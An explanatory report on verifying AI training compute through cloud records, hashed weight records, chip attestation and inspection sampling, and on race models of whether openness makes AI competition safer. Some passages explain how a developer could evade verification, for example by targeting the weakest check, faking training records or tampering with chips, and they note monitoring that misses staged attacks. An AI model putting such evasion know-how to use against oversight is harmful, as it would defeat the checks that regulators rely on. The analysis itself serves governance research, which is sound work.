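A developer that meant to cheat would target the weakest check. If three checks would each catch it 99% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, it could target the fourth and face about a 20% risk of getting caught.

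Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. Suppose a verifier knows only that training a model took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Each question of the form "was it more than X?" can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so four questions would narrow the total to within a factor of about 1.3. The developer and the verifier therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

The three main approaches differ in what the developer provides and in whom or what both sides have to trust.

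| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reporting | Chip types, chip-hours, bills, power and network use | Compute used by each customer, and probably whether it was training | The cloud company |
| Training records | Traces of model weights recorded on chips, and a full record of the run | Whether the record is genuine and the run kept to the rule | The recording software, a register of chips and a shared computing cluster |
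| Secure hardware | Code and data, in a sealed part of the chip | A signed statement about what ran | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering |

### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud companies already collect some of the information a verifier would want. To bill customers and manage their machines, they record which chips each customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such records could show a regulator how much compute a customer's work took and whether it was large-scale training. The provider wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data.

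Billing records alone could clear most customers. Even at full speed, chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s need

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

to perform 10^26 operations. A customer that rented less than that can't have crossed California's threshold on that provider's machines. With 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, the limit would be 14 million chip-hours.

For customers above the limit, the provider has to distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that programs which sort computing jobs by power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. When few jobs are training runs, that accuracy would still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them training runs, and the program is right 95% of the time about training and other work alike. It would flag nine or ten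 of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so most of the customers the provider questioned would have nothing to report. The 95% also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such programs on customers trying to hide training.

Heim and colleagues say that a cloud provider can't tell from its records what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to code and data. A verifier relying on those records also has to trust the provider, and some of Anthropic's largest providers are its shareholders and competitors.

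So far, governments have used cloud companies mainly to control who rents chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. Whether a licence is required depends on who the customers are and how much computing power they can use, not on what they compute.

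### Checking a run against records of its weights

Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself, including on chips that the developer owns. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, any change to the file produces a different one, and nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from the hash. The scheme has five steps:

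1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and calculates a hash of the copy. The developer keeps the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts.
2. The developer saves a training transcript for each run, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints). It gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript.
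3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of who owns which chip. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer loads the real transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights.
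5. If they match closely enough, the cluster checks the transcript against the rule, such as a limit on total FLOP, and reports only the result.

The scheme works because a model's weights depend almost entirely on the settings and data that produced them. Even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, the part stored on one chip could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values. A developer would probably find it very hard to invent another training history that led to the same weights. Repeating a training run can only reproduce the weights approximately, because small differences between chips make the results of identical runs diverge.

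Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the cluster repeats only a sample of it. If a transcript contains 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the cluster repeats ten of them, it does about 1% of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would take 1,000 chips about a month. Shavit expects developers to accept 1% overhead much more readily than 20%.

The main gap is in the fourth step, because nobody has a transcript check that is provably hard to fool. Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier method that lets a developer prove it trained a particular model. Other researchers later found ways to defeat the original version. Shavit wanted a better method that the verifier could run quickly, but that a developer would need an impractical amount of computing to fool with a fake. He left finding such a method to future work.

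### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can sample chips at random, much as evaluators can sample agent transcripts. If a share p of the chips hold records of a run that broke the rule, and inspectors check n chips, the chance that they find at least one such record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a run passes a limit of 10^26 FLOP and continues on 32,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips. Each chip makes a record at random times, once every ten days on average, and inspectors look back over 30 days in which the run was already above the limit. A chip used in the run has a 1 − e^−3 ≈ 95% chance of having made at least one record in that time, so the chance p that inspecting one randomly chosen chip exposes the run is about 0.32 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30. Ten such inspections would expose the run about 97% of the time.

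If an international agency has to search a larger pool of chips for the same run, p is smaller.

| Chips in the pool | Share with records (p) | 10 inspected | 100 inspected | 1,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

As with transcripts, these figures hold only if the inspectors draw the sample themselves, at random, and recognise what they find. Each choice must also be independent of the others, and the list of chips must be complete. If the chips used for the run aren't on the list, p is zero and no number of inspections will find them.

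Records made before a run reaches the compute limit can't show a violation, because a permitted run would have left the same records. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach at least twice the limit. A verifier that wants to catch smaller violations can use a lower limit in the calculation.

One estimate found that a 90% chance of detecting any training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Epoch AI more recently counted 20.2 million chips worldwide. If the rest of the estimate still holds, an inspection agency would need about 470 inspectors for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about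 47 for California's threshold of 10^26.

### Chips that attest to what they ran

Many chips already contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the maker's signature, and it can then issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. Anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model.

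Nvidia's H100 has such an environment, which cloud customers use to keep their data private. But a frontier run uses thousands of chips. Ansari, citing an earlier study, says that attestation on AI chips didn't yet cover work spread over several of them, though Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the existing tools as a patchwork and proposes combining them with tamper-evident cameras and building entry logs into a proof that covers a whole data centre.

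Attestation requires the most trust in the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier versions of these sealed areas. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually undermine a chip's protections, and would add physical inspections because such attacks usually leave visible damage. A foreign government might also distrust a chip's maker. Ansari thinks it is more realistic to require hardware that shows signs of tampering, as with the seals and cameras in nuclear inspections, than hardware that nobody can tamper with.

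A more ambitious idea is to build a counter into the chip to count the chip's operations. One design uses up to 10,000 small security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each. They would use at most about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, so the counters would take up little space. The difficulties are designing and testing them and waiting for new chips to replace old ones.

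### Six layers of verification

No single verification method covers everything, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent ones. They interviewed 18 experts and considered rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | New technology needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust | Yes |
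| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Technical, practical and security problems | Yes |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total compute, for example from power use, while trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | No |
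| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and computer access | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings | No |

The last three methods could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 88%. But they all depend partly on the same employees, so the actual chance would probably be lower.

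On-site inspections, which this list doesn't treat as a separate layer, also need no new technology. Ansari rates them as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors check chip use at declared sites continuously. If the available checks couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This check reveals no trade secrets, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

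### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed.

| Mechanism | State in 2026 | Known scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | In daily use for billing | Each provider's own customers |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Rises with the number of sites |
| Checks on a chip's location | Possible soon | Under $1 million over several years |
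| Attestation of whole training runs | Needs research | Commercial versions exist for cloud security |
| Network tap for a data centre | Design | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration device |
| Operation counter in the chip | Design, no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Checking of training transcripts | Needs research | Unknown |

The location checks time how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. These checks are the closest to becoming law. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported AI chips, and that the Senate's defence bill includes a version of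 it. A chip's location shows whether someone has smuggled it, but not what it computes.

The cost estimate for the network tap is low because it covers only a demonstration device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specified the tap's parts in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* but have not built it. The tap would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later ask for the data behind any hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines such taps with an evaluation environment that discloses results only in an agreed format. No digital part of the system has to be trusted by both sides, because its security relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing anything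 else, would replace the repeated computation and cross-checks if they become practical. They still require far too much computing for large training runs.

A few companies are building products to verify compute use. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing, a firm of about 50 people. The software runs in a chip's sealed area and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the chip is training a model or running a particular one. Amodo Design repeats parts of a data centre's work to confirm that it is running an approved model. Both methods need the inspected company's cooperation, and neither can detect training at a hidden site.

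These products still need hostile testing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan to learn which combinations of checks survive an attack, and at what cost. The Emirati company G42 has promised to track its American chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. A US official called this a voluntary pilot (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*), but at that point G42 had said only that it intended to build the system.

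Some people who advise governments doubt that any of this could support an agreement yet. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist today.

### Limits that better devices would not remove

Cloud reporting works best when the developer and the owner of the chips are different companies. Google, Meta and xAI run their own machines, and Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute. But such a company would be reporting on its own conduct, so a verifier would also need inspections or secure hardware.

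A verifier also needs to know which companies own chips and where they keep them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner (15.7 million of 20.2 million), but the sites in its database held only 15%. A treaty body with access to sales records and declarations would do better, but the remaining gap is large compared with the tens of thousands of chips needed for a single training run at California's threshold.

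Training is hard to distinguish from serving customers because both use the same chips. It is getting harder because reinforcement learning, like serving customers, consists largely of generating text. In the earlier example of a model that writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, 200 of every 260 operations go into writing. Outside measurements such as power use might not separate this from ordinary service, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Shavit suggests recording weights during serving too, because they keep changing during training but not while a model only answers queries.

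Better verification may also expose more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections could determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. A formula like 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance of at least one detection in n independent checks that each succeed with probability p, can't settle how much uncertainty to accept for AI either.

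Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. If better methods let a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, and so a tenth of the chips, inspectors searching a pool of 10 million chips would have to check about 10,000 instead of 1,000 for the same chance of detecting the run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks at known sites to keep working as the compute needed falls, but think the search for hidden sites would fail first. Even a perfectly verified compute total shows only that a developer obeyed the rule, and Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to determine whether the rule addresses the danger.

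Growth in computing power also limits how long an agreement can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier development while chips keep improving. Each month, a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one illustrative case, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. By Ansari's figures, however, it would take five and a half to eight years for enough chips to have operation counters.

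## Whether openness makes competition safer or more dangerous

Better verification would let rival developers see more of each other's work. In some models of a technology race, that knowledge makes a disaster more likely, because a team that sees a competitor close behind cuts its safety work to stay ahead. Under other conditions secrecy is more dangerous, because each side may greatly overestimate its rival. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI companies.

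### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

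Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. Differences in capability are often larger than that when µ is 4, but never when µ is 0.5.

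Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. It depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and assume that neither knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

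s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e) = 1

Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(1 + e), which here is x/2. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one gives up safety to improve its chances. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

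When both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Call it Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal at

s = Δ/e

so a leader that is any more careful invites the laggard to overtake it. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 42%.

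The risk went up in this case because public knowledge made close races more dangerous, and that outweighed the safety it added to lopsided ones. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 whoever it is racing. If it learns that its rival is at 1.1, it cuts safety to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can take full precautions.

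The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for other values.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Public knowledge makes the race safer in the fourth row, and at an enmity of 0.5 it does so whenever µ is below about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it to themselves otherwise. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

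The safest column is no longer an option, which leaves a choice between the last two. In 2013 a research group could hardly tell how close it was to powerful AI, but developers can now forecast much of a model's performance before training it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### When a small lead settles little

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

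chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) ÷ (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and over 99.9% when m is 100.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether public knowledge helps. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below m = 6, two evenly matched rivals gain little by cutting safety, so learning that they are close does less harm. Learning that they are far apart still helps, because a state that knows it can't catch up stops taking risks to win.

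Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their model so that the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This raises the risk because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The extension fits AI well, since any of several companies can have a serious accident, whether or not it is ahead.

Openness could make competition between AI companies safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is. If a developer that falls slightly behind can keep selling its models and catch up next year, the race is not very decisive, and knowing where everyone stands should reduce the risk. However, Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, points out that if capabilities grow steeply enough, a small early lead can turn into an overwhelming advantage. In that case, publishing which companies are ahead could be dangerous.

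The answer may also change as the technology matures, with openness about capabilities safest early on and most dangerous near the end. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and speed began to take priority over caution.

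### The missile gap

Secrecy can also speed up a race. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warns that if a country invests heavily in compute and nobody can see what it is for, its rivals may invest more out of fear. The paper gives the example of the Cold War missile gap, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

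In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, but in 1961 the Americans learned that it had 4 long-range missiles to their 40. Khrushchev had hoped that the United States would give up a race it thought it had lost, but it sped up instead.

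The history also shows the limits of the argument, because the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after it learned it was ahead. Either the correct information came too late to stop the build-up, or the government had other reasons to continue.

Other cases in the same paper suggest that openness can instead intensify competition. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik openly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't race to match it. The four examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

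For AI, the missile gap is an argument for disclosure that others can check. Khrushchev had made a public statement about Soviet missile capabilities, but it was false and the Americans couldn't verify it. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could alarm its competitors in the same way. A data centre that only serves customers could also alarm a foreign government that mistakes it for the site of a secret training run. Sastry and colleagues think that more transparency about compute would usually calm such fears, though they acknowledge, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, that it could intensify a race in some cases.

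### What the models assume

In both race models, capability is fixed, so a team that learns its rival's score doesn't get any better at building AI. That assumption is roughly right for a published FLOP total, but published training code can help rivals build better AI.

Both models also assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree widely. Evidence that a system is riskier than its builders believed could make all developers more careful, and neither model includes that effect.

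"Public information" in these models covers only capabilities. No team can see how careful its rival is before choosing its own safety level, and no team can make a binding promise. The dangerous result in the close race depends on these conditions. If the teams could watch each other's precautions and respond when either reduced them, they could agree to be careful.

So the models describe companies that can't verify an agreement better than they describe companies that can. The researchers who built them say much the same. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of a race to the bottom and note that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements require. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements, where information would let each side base its conduct on the other's, to later research.

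*The IAEA Solution* uses a related model to examine one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer because both sides lose if it breaks down. However, when being first is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

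### Position, methods and risk

A company can disclose how far ahead it is, how its methods work or how risky its systems are, and each kind of disclosure has different benefits and harms.

| What the company reveals | Examples | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position | Training compute, capability scores | Governments can prepare; rivals stop imagining the worst | Close rivals may cut safety |
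| Its methods | Code, model design, training recipes | More people can use and check the work | Rivals and hidden projects catch up |
| Its risks | Incident reports, tests of monitoring | Outsiders find flaws; rivals copy precautions | Attackers may learn of weak points |

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) assesses most kinds of openness separately. He is most worried about openness about science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be closer together, and a team with a small lead can't pause without being overtaken. In his example, a team needs six more months to build and test safety controls after the rest of its AI works. A team a year ahead could take the time, but a team two months ahead would lose its lead. The same problem would arise if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

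In the race model, if a company's publications shrink its lead from 0.6 to 0.2, its safety level at full enmity also falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

This worry is narrower today than in 2017. Bostrom notes that once developers have equal algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Few organisations can spend as much on compute as Anthropic does, so published methods would bring the existing leaders closer together without creating many new ones. But better methods also lower the cost of reaching a given capability, which helps a smaller or hidden project later.

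Bostrom finds openness about safety techniques and risk analysis "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct that. He also welcomes openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to hurry, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model.

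He is undecided about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

Bostrom also thinks a developer might publish freely at first and stop when the technology becomes dangerous, since early results would have spread anyway. But a policy that a company can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. Keeping methods secret also makes it more likely that a small group will control the technology.

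### The AI Futures Project's plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The slowdown would depend on an agreement between the United States and China. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, named "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

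Cotra explains that under total research transparency, anyone could see nearly everything a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment those researchers can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected, even from the researchers.

Training and experiments would take place in data centres that keep the weights in a sealed database. The centres would send out no more than about one megabyte per second, and the public could read all of it. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days and use the entire connection.

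The plan accepts Bostrom's point that published methods bring rivals closer together, but concludes that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if every rival saw them at once, because inventing one would give no advantage. The group's example is a model that reasons in a form people can't read. Each developer is now tempted to build one in case a competitor does. With total transparency, each developer would see that nobody else was trying, and its competitors would immediately get any gain from going first.

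That argument depends on the rest of the plan, in which the two governments would limit how fast companies may advance and openness would help enforce the limits. If companies published everything without any limits, they would be in the situation Bostrom fears, where everyone has the same methods and nobody can stop without falling behind.

The AI Futures Project also describes a weaker version of total transparency, called filtered transparency. Researchers and chips would stay inside a secure boundary, where auditors from both countries could see enough to check compliance with the agreement. The two governments would remove sensitive passages from reports before releasing them to the public. Researchers could still go home with knowledge of the methods. The group very roughly estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under total transparency, 47% under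 filtered transparency, and 14% under a third version that would forbid researchers to leave or communicate.

If those guesses are about right, filtering protects only another fifth of the methods and gives up most of the public scrutiny. The group prefers total transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than hidden projects. Someone who feared hidden projects more would choose the third version. The group concedes that its members are not security experts, and that companies required to publish every result might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

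In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, while many of the systems for checking them don't exist yet. Both governments would also have to trust each other not to use inspections to spy. By his account, the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

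Cotra, who works at METR, likes the idea but doubts it will happen, because it would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and give up much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, and says they will miss problems they haven't thought of if they have to know in advance what they are looking for. For METR's study of four companies' internal agents, each question had to have an obvious connection to risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but couldn't ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models.

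### Publishing the evidence about risk

Two months later, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) made the more modest proposal that companies and outside evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions about risk. She thinks the debate about verifying companies' safety claims has started too early, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She argues that companies and evaluators first need to produce far more evidence about whether people could lose control of AI systems and how well current precautions work.

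She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's precautions, which they now do mainly through public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set standards, and would probably put more weight on safety than company staff do. Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. She writes that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to her ideal, although METR published its methods without its prompts or code.

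Cotra doesn't ask for training recipes, so her proposal avoids most of Bostrom's objection to open methods. But she wants companies to describe their precautions in enough detail for a competitor to reproduce them, and some of those precautions are training methods. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Evidence about risk can also help competitors, which is why Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

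### Imitators and attackers

The atomic bomb is the strongest historical case for keeping methods secret. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to research that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. They also note that demonstrating that something works can attract competitors. A company that reveals only a result, without the method, may therefore still help imitators, because they learn which line of research to fund.

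Sastry and colleagues add that leaked reports on training compute could help firms or countries rediscover a method sooner.

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends mostly on how detailed it is. If a developer publishes that its monitoring missed 30% of staged attacks, researchers learn that the monitoring is weak, and so does anyone planning a real attack. If it also publishes the prompts that got through, attackers can use them. The developer could reduce the harm by fixing the flaw before publishing the details. However, some flaws have no quick fix, and those may be the ones the public most needs to know about.

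### Pacing depends on knowing what rivals do

Cotra writes that by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and some researchers and company leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so it can safely promise to keep slowing down only if it will find out when its rivals aren't doing the same.

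The race model shows how much anyone enforcing a safety agreement would need to know. Suppose two equally capable companies are at full enmity. Without an agreement, both cut safety to zero, disaster is certain, and each gets a payoff of 0. If both promise full safety and keep the promise, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one company secretly cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 while the other keeps its promise, the cheater wins every time and has an expected payoff of 0.99.

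Now let q be the chance that the other company notices in time to respond, which returns both to the race that is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth

(1 − q) × 0.99

This falls below 0.5 once q exceeds about 49%. In this simplified case, monitoring that catches about half of all violations is enough to sustain the agreement.

The words "in time" matter as much as the percentage. A delay like the nine months before OpenAI published its loss figures would be a problem for OpenAI's proposed limits based on log-perplexity, because a rival would learn of a broken limit too late to do much about it.

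Before companies can negotiate a limit, they need to know roughly how far along the others are. If they share that information and the talks then fail, they are left in the model's most dangerous case, a close race that everyone knows is close.

A trusted intermediary could reduce this danger. Companies would report their figures to it in confidence, and it would tell them only whether everyone had kept to the limit. Technical verification could eventually serve the same purpose with less trust. But companies can't agree on a limit without some shared view of what is dangerous. According to Cotra, they don't have one yet, and an intermediary that reported only compliance would do little to create it.
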